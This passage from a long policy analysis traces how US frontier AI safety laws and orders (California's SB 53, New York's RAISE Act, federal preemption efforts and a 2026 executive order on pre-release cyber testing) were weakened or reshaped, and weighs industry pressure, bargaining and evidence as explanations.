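After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. The experts wanted the public to learn what AI developers know about risks sooner than it had learned what tobacco companies were hiding about cancer. They also called third-party risk assessment "essential" because developers alone could not fully understand the dangers of their own technology.

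Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, on the report. On 16 July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee added a requirement that an independent auditor check every year whether a large developer was following its own safety protocol. The committee's July analysis of *SB 53* (2025) compared self-assessment to students grading their own exams. Critics had warned that there were too few qualified auditors and no settled standards, so the committee delayed the requirement until 2030. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill 9–0 despite objections from technology companies.

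Four weeks later the Consumer Technology Association (2025), a trade group with more than 1,200 member companies, asked Newsom to veto SB 53 if it reached him in that form. It had "major concerns" about the audits and argued that adding them moved the bill in the wrong direction. The amended text of 5 September no longer required audits. The privacy committee explained that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed more than a dozen changes. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Instead of publishing their risk assessments of models they used internally, developers would send the state confidential summaries.

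The July text counted any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident that the developer had to report, but the final text counts a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a frontier model without triggering this reporting duty.

The strictest remaining duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Each must:

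- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' part in them;
- report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

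SB 53 doesn't say how safe a model has to be. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so developers can weaken their commitments about as easily as under the Seoul pledge. For the smallest company subject to these duties, the maximum fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue per violation.

The Assembly passed the final version 45–7, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a 29–8 vote in the Senate. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he presented it in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states.

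SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. No fines under it appear to have been made public by early December 2026, but outsiders would have trouble spotting a lapse because the public-records law does not cover incident reports and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027. California's Department of Justice estimated that enforcement would require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and told legislators that it could not carry out the bill without new funding.

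The signing of SB 53 casts doubt on part of the veto message. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and exempts companies with lower revenue from most duties. It also does no more than SB 1047 to account for where people use a model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed out the problem with scope in a letter that the privacy committee reproduced, and the expert report also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. So the scope of SB 1047 was probably not enough on its own to make Newsom veto it. He could reply that a crude threshold does less harm in a law that mainly requires disclosure, and that he now had the evidence he had asked for.

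It would also be hard to argue that Newsom opposed all regulation of frontier models, because he promised to find another approach, commissioned the report and signed a bill based on it. The bill he vetoed and the one he signed differed mainly in how much the state could demand of developers before anything went wrong. The state's chamber of commerce thanked him for the veto (CalChamber, 2024), but that doesn't show that its lobbying caused his decision.

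### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would have died if Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by the end of the year, and technology companies lobbied against it while it awaited her decision. Hochul first proposed replacing nearly the whole text with one modelled on California's SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides settled on a version that was based on California's law but kept some stricter terms. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature would amend it in 2026.

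| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers may not release them | No ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
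| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |

The release ban was the only clause in this comparison that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. The rest of the agreement was less one-sided. New York kept a reporting deadline one-fifth as long as California's, and it requires developers to describe their precautions "in detail", while California requires only their "approach". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and charge them for its costs. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Hochul signed it eight days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which suggests she wanted some law of this kind and not only a reason to reject a strict one.

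It is less clear when New York dropped outside audits. The Consumer Technology Association complained in August 2025 that the bill on its way to Hochul required them, and California's privacy committee also said so. However, the committee's footnote links to version A of the bill, and New York passed version B. CSIS reports only that the audits were in the initial version, met "fierce opposition" and were missing from the signed one. Legislators may have removed them before the June vote, in which case Hochul's negotiations did not cause the change. The timing is also unclear for whistleblower protections, which were in the initial version but not the final one.

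### Audits in Illinois and a second attempt in California

Illinois had approved its own frontier AI bill, SB 315, by the time of the CSIS comparison. It requires frontier developers to submit to third-party evaluation, a duty that California and New York dropped from their bills. Evaluators must report violations they find and can face penalties if they fail in their duties. Otherwise the bill resembles SB 53, with the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents. CSIS worries that the duties on evaluators could discourage independent researchers, who often do this work. The bill's approval makes it harder to argue that an audit duty could never survive industry opposition.

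In 2026 California returned to audits in a milder form. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would originally have created a state commission for AI standards and safety and required the state to develop minimum standards for compliance. Amendments on 24 August removed both provisions and clarified that no company had to undergo an audit. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. It requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", private bodies with the expertise to assess AI risks. AB 1405, which he signed the same day, creates a public register of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they check.

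The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the August amendments but still opposed SB 813. It argued that the state should decide which uses of AI need an audit before it starts approving auditors. A year earlier, other trade groups had resisted compulsory audits partly because the auditing profession was immature. If legislators accepted both arguments, they could not require audits until there were enough capable auditors, and could not set up a system for approving auditors until they had required audits. The alliance does suggest a way to avoid this, which is for California to build on established national and international standards and accreditation processes instead of creating its own.

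The alliance also fears that SB 813 would make companies feel obliged to buy audits as a legal defence. Under the bill, if someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a recognised standard is relevant to the case. Supporters of audits could see this effect as the bill's main strength, because it gives companies a reason to hire an auditor even though the law doesn't force them to.

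### What survived, and how close it is to Anthropic's proposal

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic published in July 2025. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models, and take steps to reduce those risks.

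The frameworks differ in scope. SB 1047 placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 and RAISE cover only developers. The European code includes harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation, that no state bill covers. Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations also covers more models than the state threshold of 10²⁶. By public estimates, three models had passed 10²⁶ by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, while about fifteen lay between the two thresholds. The count of three is probably too low, since Anthropic assumed in its letter supporting SB 53 that the law would cover its own models.

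CSIS found that the strictest versions of the bills failed everywhere, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. It suggests that SB 53 had a lock-in effect, with New York and Massachusetts moving towards California's less controversial text once it was settled. Illinois is a partial exception because of its audits.

Anthropic offered its proposal as a model for legislators at any level of government. It applied only to the largest developers and consisted mostly of disclosure duties, and CSIS ranks it with the Seoul commitments as the lightest of the nine. SB 53 goes further in some respects, such as requiring developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights, while CSIS found no security measures in Anthropic's proposal. But SB 53 covers fewer companies than the proposal would have. The privacy committee took a $100 million revenue threshold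 from the proposal in July, and legislators raised it to $500 million in September.

SB 53 is even closer to what Anthropic had requested for SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic wanted to limit state enforcement before a catastrophe mainly to cases where a developer failed to publish or follow a safety plan, or lied about it. Under SB 53, California can fine developers for those failures, for not reporting incidents, and for little else. To make up for the limits on enforcement, Anthropic had offered a clause that would increase developers' liability by having courts consider the quality of a developer's plan when deciding who was liable for a catastrophe, but SB 53 does not include it.

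### Who asked for each cut

The table below lists the main cuts and the requests in the letters and official analyses discussed so far. Lobbyists also make requests in meetings and phone calls, so an empty entry does not mean that nobody asked for that cut.

| Clause | What happened to it | Who had asked in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division (SB 1047) | Abolished in August 2024; the final bill had a board instead | Anthropic |
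| Checks on computing customers (SB 1047) | Absent from SB 53 | Anthropic |
| Full shutdown (SB 1047) | Absent from all later state bills that became law | Nobody named; CSIS mentions feedback from AI companies |
| Audits from 2030 (SB 53) | Removed in September 2025 | Consumer Technology Association |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors (SB 53) | Removed in September 2025 | Anthropic, about SB 1047 |
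| $10 million maximum fine (SB 53) | Cut to $1 million | Nobody named; trade groups called even $1 million excessive |
| Attorney general's power to redefine who is covered (SB 53) | Replaced by yearly advice to legislators | Nobody named |
| $100 million revenue threshold (SB 53) | Raised to $500 million | Nobody named; Anthropic had suggested $100 million |
| Ban on releasing high-risk models (RAISE) | Removed in December 2025 | Nobody named; CSIS thinks industry opposition was the likely cause |
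| State commission and standards (SB 813) | Removed in August 2026 | Business Software Alliance opposed the bill and welcomed the cut |

The record is clearest for SB 53's audits. A public objection came after the vote to add them and before the amendment that removed them, and the committee gave opposition as the reason for the removal. The record on the shutdown duty is surprisingly thin. Anthropic's seven-page letter of July 2024 did not ask legislators to remove that duty, although the company objected to letting courts order the deletion of a model's weights.

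### Pressure, bargaining or evidence

Evidence changed California's bill in some ways. Its provisions on incident reports, disclosure and whistleblower protection match recommendations in the expert report. But evidence explains the September cuts poorly. Legislators removed the audits even though the experts had called outside assessment essential, and made the size test stricter despite the experts' warning against judging developers by size. A defender of the cuts could say that the report recommended outside tests of models, which are not quite the same as yearly audits of whether a company follows its own rules. The shortage of auditors was also a real problem, but the 2030 start date had already allowed for it, and legislators could have postponed the audits further instead of deleting them.

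Industry pressure better explains the cuts. The committee's own explanation supports this, and several of the changes match written requests. But the industry was divided. Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that it would "formalize practices" that leading developers already followed, while the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed eight business and technology groups as opponents. Some of these groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments. Others had a reason to keep objecting, since a group that said it was satisfied would lose its chance of further concessions. Trade groups lost on incident reporting and the new whistleblower rules. They also failed to get a 60-day period in which companies could correct violations without a fine.

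Bargaining fits the legislators' conduct best. Wiener had passed a strict bill by a wide margin and seen it vetoed, so in 2025 he needed the governor's signature. New York's sponsors were in a similar position after Hochul proposed her rewrite. Legislators who cared about the risks would have accepted a weaker law rather than none, as Bloc A did in the earlier voting example. They would also have fought for the clauses they thought they could save, as New York's legislators did with the 72-hour deadline.

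This account and the one about industry pressure can both be true, because a legislator may drop a clause to win over a governor who has been listening to companies. The published letters don't show whether Newsom and Hochul preferred milder laws because companies had persuaded them, because they feared AI businesses would leave, or because they thought strict rules were premature.

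## The federal attempt to override state AI laws

By the time Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration had already spent months trying to stop states from writing such laws. They wanted federal law to override state law, which is called preemption. They said that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down. Critics suspected them of wanting no regulation at all, or of serving AI investors who fund election campaigns.

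### From Biden's order to a failed moratorium

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used an emergency law from the Korean War to require frontier developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to share the results of their safety tests, though they did not have to pass the tests. President Trump revoked the order and then, in Executive Order 14179, told agencies to find and undo measures taken under it.

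In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as one clause in a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz wrote a Senate version that used federal broadband money as leverage over the states. The Senate voted the moratorium down 99–1.

The moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which is what we would expect from people who wanted no rules. But Senate procedure partly explains the lack of federal rules. Budget bills of this kind can pass with a simple majority, but they may only contain provisions that affect the budget, so a full safety code would not have qualified. A sponsor who wanted a national standard later could have supported the moratorium as a stopgap, although ten years is a long time for a temporary measure.

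Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, and said the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. It did not propose a national standard for frontier models.

### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying so in a statute. Courts can also find that a statute preempts state law by implication, for example because nobody could obey both laws, or because Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. A federal agency's rules can also preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress gave the agency.

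An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, so it cannot cancel a state law. State AI laws stay in force until a court strikes them down or Congress preempts them, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. A president can still order federal lawyers to sue a state, and can try to withhold grants from it.

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, tried both. The text, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave three complaints about state laws. They create a patchwork that is especially hard on start-ups, they push "ideological bias" into models, and they sometimes regulate business outside the state. The order then gave these instructions:

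- The attorney general must create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and deny the states on it their "non-deployment" funds from a federal broadband programme.
- Other agencies must consider withholding grants from states that enact or enforce such laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
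- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models once Commerce has published its list.
- Two White House advisers must write a recommendation to Congress for a single federal framework.

The order bars the recommendation from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, AI infrastructure such as data centres, or a state government's own use of AI. These exemptions limit only the recommendation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

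The order mentions only one state law, Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination". But Commerce also had to look for laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information, and the California and New York frontier laws consist mostly of disclosure duties. The complaint about start-ups doesn't fit those two laws well, because their strictest duties apply only to large developers.

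Most agencies were slow to carry out the order. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, found that only the Justice Department met its deadline, in a review published by the WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. By late June, Commerce had not published its list, which was due on 11 March. The communications regulator needed that list before it could start work on a disclosure standard, the only national rule the order asked any agency to consider.

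The FTC proposed its policy statement on 1 July by a 2–0 vote. It claimed that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EFF (2026), a digital rights group, replied in its comments that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone. It also argued that the First Amendment does not let a federal agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. By then Colorado had replaced the law.

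### The case against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job, rather than frontier AI specifically. It required the companies that make or use these systems to disclose information and prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026. Fifteen days later the Justice Department asked to join the suit, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

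The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The act required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, but it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads the department's civil rights division, said that laws requiring companies "to infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal".

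This argument has little to do with a patchwork of state laws, since the department's objection would be the same if all fifty states had copied Colorado's act word for word. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department did not argue in its complaint that the act interfered with commerce between states, although that was the first legal ground listed in Trump's order. The case is therefore better evidence that officials disliked what Colorado's law required than that they wanted uniformity.

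Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the department intervened. WLF's review counts the pause and a court order three days later as the task force's first victory. Cooper and colleagues describe a narrower promise not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled, and note that the department's announcement did not mention the task force.

Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on 14 May, before any court had decided whether the act was constitutional. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but it probably wasn't the only cause. The state had already postponed the act, and its attorney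 general was sceptical of it before the federal government got involved.

The task force does not appear to have challenged California's SB 53 or any other frontier law by late November 2026. Officials may have no objection to those laws, or may doubt that they would win. In Colorado the department could join a suit that a company had already brought, and WLF's review expects it to have more trouble in cases it starts alone. It might struggle to find a leading developer to sue over SB 53, since Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI now wants Congress to build on it. (In November the department announced a second task force, on the misuse of AI. As Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports, that group coordinates criminal and civil enforcement.)

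### What the proposed national standards contained

A government that sincerely wanted one national standard would probably propose one eventually. The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026, eight months after the Action Plan. They called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens", but left the drafting to legislators.

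Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that month that would override only the state laws that conflicted with it. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, permanent and have it help agencies develop voluntary practices.

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed proposal for frontier models, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

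| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | No enforcement of AI laws for ten years | None |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Lawsuits and lost grants | None, though one agency was to consider a disclosure standard |
| White House recommendations (March 2026) | Congress should preempt "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" standard for Congress to write |
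| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | No laws specifically on developing AI models for three years | Safety disclosures, incident reports, whistleblower protection and compulsory outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | No new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk | Risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and emergency orders |

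The two later proposals are hard to explain as attempts to prevent regulation. Both require the outside audits that industry groups had persuaded California to drop. According to the summary published by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No enacted state frontier law contains this power. Violations of the act could cost up to $10 million per day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

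The June draft would still have taken considerable power from the states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could have kept general laws, such as those on fraud or negligence, and rules about how people use an AI system after its release. But they could not have regulated the development of models, even for risks that the federal rules did not cover. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

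The administration's position is less clear. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, yet Trump had signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity days earlier. The White House probably wants one standard, but a much weaker one than Obernolte and Trahan proposed.

Supporting a federal AI law is different from supporting limits on state laws. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

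### What the companies asked for

Companies' published positions are more informative than their lobbying filings, because a company that lists "AI preemption" as a subject could be on either side. In its March 2025 suggestions for the Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state rules for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Fifteen months later, it proposed much more in return for such relief. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published two days before the June draft, suggested that Congress copy the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt state laws on the same risks, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year.

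OpenAI also wanted CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their release, once the centre had enough staff and expertise. The blueprint thus accepted the compulsory vetting that Altman had opposed a year earlier, but under it CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

OpenAI may have become more worried about the risks, and the blueprint has many pages on AI systems that speed up AI research. But Illinois had also approved compulsory outside evaluation by June 2026, so a federal audit would have added less to OpenAI's burden than it would have a year earlier. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted courts to read any preemption clause "narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority".

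### Campaign money and the midterms

Investors and companies also spent money on the 2026 elections to Congress. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donors announced these sums early in the campaign, and they are not totals from election filings.

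Brockman's donations seem inconsistent with OpenAI's blueprint, in which the company praises the RAISE Act as a foundation for federal law. He gave the money personally, so his views and the company's may differ. A donor could also oppose a state law and later accept its contents in a federal one.

The text of Executive Order 14365 gives some support to the idea that the administration was serving donors. The order gave the president's special adviser on AI, who was then the venture capitalist David Sacks, a part in almost every step, including advising on which state laws to challenge. The timing fits that idea less well, because the House passed the moratorium three months before Leading the Future existed. That group's money therefore cannot explain how the campaign for preemption began, although some of its backers had donated to politicians before. The moratorium also lost 99–1 despite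 industry support. A president who sincerely thought that regulation would make the United States lose the race with China could have signed the same order, and would have attracted the same donors.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news site Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided few races. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any new law will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

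Sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast explains that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, while the federal law would override weaker ones. A floor would guarantee a minimum level of safety nationwide, but companies could still face different rules in different states. People who mainly worry about conflicting state rules therefore have a reason to oppose a floor even if they support every duty in the bill. People who object to regulation itself will oppose those duties with or without a floor.

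## The US order on testing models before release

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, but only to selected organisations. The company feared that criminals could use it for devastating attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Holding the model back cost Anthropic sales, although the warning also advertised the model's capabilities. Within weeks the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's testing requirements, was drafting a plan to examine such models before release.

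### A testing centre and talk of an "FDA for AI"

Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing requiring the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. Some officials publicly likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration implied that developers would have to prove a model safe before selling it, as drug companies do with medicines.

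The government already had a testing centre, the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Under agreements from 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", but testing continued, and in 2026 CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

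According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the planned executive order would have built on those agreements, largely by adding a way to coordinate the agencies involved. It was much milder than the talk of an FDA had suggested.

### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the following afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some guests were already on their way to Washington.

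Few people have explained the cancellation on the record. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) also quotes him saying the order "could have been a blocker". *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that Musk denied killing it. Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to questions from Axios.

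The rest of the account comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, each spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March but still advised the president. In Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, a senior White House official said Sacks had reviewed the text that week and had seemed generally happy with it. According to the official, Sacks began to voice concern on Wednesday night that the voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. The next morning, the official said, he called Trump without telling even his own staff and "derailed it".

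These accounts agree that the calls took place but differ on how much they mattered. Semafor reported that the three men persuaded the White House to call off the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for calling it off was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the callers only had to appeal to a view he already held. The same source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", a phrase that Lennett later attributed to Sacks.

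The sources may also have been biased. An official who had spent weeks on the order had a reason to blame one outsider for its failure, and people close to the callers had a reason to exaggerate the callers' influence. Several news reports may also rely on the same few people, so four articles can't be counted as four independent accounts.

The industry was divided. Semafor's unnamed source said OpenAI supported the order, and Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting. Before the planned signing, KEYT reported that some companies had asked for a shorter review, such as 14 days.

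Companies could have declined to take part in the testing, so the order would have done little to hold back Meta and xAI, which were trying to catch up. That weakens a cynical reading of this split, based on Stigler's theory, in which the leading developers supported the order to hinder those rivals. The leaders also already let CAISI test their models, so the order would have changed less for them than its critics feared.

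### Thirty days instead of ninety

Politico published the draft on 22 May in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026), and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* drew on a copy from a separate source. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, in private on 2 June. Pompilio (2026) calls the two texts "nearly identical" in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, though the lobbying firm BGR describes two notable differences in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

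| | Draft for 21 May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a covered model | Up to 90 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before |
| Mandatory licensing | The section on frontier models authorises none | The same disclaimer |
| Tests that decide which models are covered | Classified, led by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified; the NSA director makes the decision |
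| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST |

The shorter window is a smaller concession than it looks, because both texts say "up to" and make access voluntary. Under the May draft, a developer could have offered the government a single week. The change mainly lowers what officials can expect from a company that wants to seem cooperative. Early press descriptions made the draft sound stricter than it was. On 20 May, Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described access "at least 90 days before public release", which is a minimum, although the leaked text set a maximum.

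The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners get it before everybody else, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Many reports also wrongly described the 30 days as a countdown to public release.

Trump's description of the draft as a possible "blocker" fits its wording poorly, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* pointed out after the leak. Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted Trump to sign but still took the objection seriously. A developer that waits 90 days releases its model later than a competitor that doesn't. CAISI might also lack the staff for the work, since companies had recently released six models within three months. The two thought the cybersecurity threats from frontier models justified these drawbacks. They also warned that if the order were dropped, the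 government would get access through back channels, on terms officials set case by case.

The disclaimer about licensing says only that "nothing in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not stop the government from using its powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models.

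### How the signed process works

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) joint responsibility for the scheme and 60 days to design it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires them first to develop classified benchmarks of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA director then consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the threshold is secret, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model has crossed it.

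If the model is covered, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The two then choose the trusted partners together. With early access, defenders such as banks can use the model to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get a similar tool. A new clearinghouse under the Treasury is supposed to organise this work by checking reported flaws, deciding which are most urgent and distributing patches.

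The order doesn't say what should happen if the tests go badly. It lets a developer release a model that alarms the NSA, or skip the tests altogether. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the next budget. In the CSET scheme's terms, the government had incurred few sunk costs.

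The scheme also covers only hacking, one of the three severe risks officials usually cite. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. This suggests the government was frightened by Mythos in particular more than it was concerned about frontier AI in general.

The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so putting it in charge does not reveal the government's motive. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, safer infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Early access would also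 serve that aim. Officials probably wanted both, but the published text does not show which mattered more.

The order does not mention CAISI, which had been doing this kind of testing, though it requires consultation with CAISI's parent agency. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the models and how much the public sees. Moving the work from a standards agency towards an intelligence agency would make the results harder for the public to see, even if the tests improved.

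### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was supposed to fill in the details, including how the government would protect a developer's secrets. The National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which submitted joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

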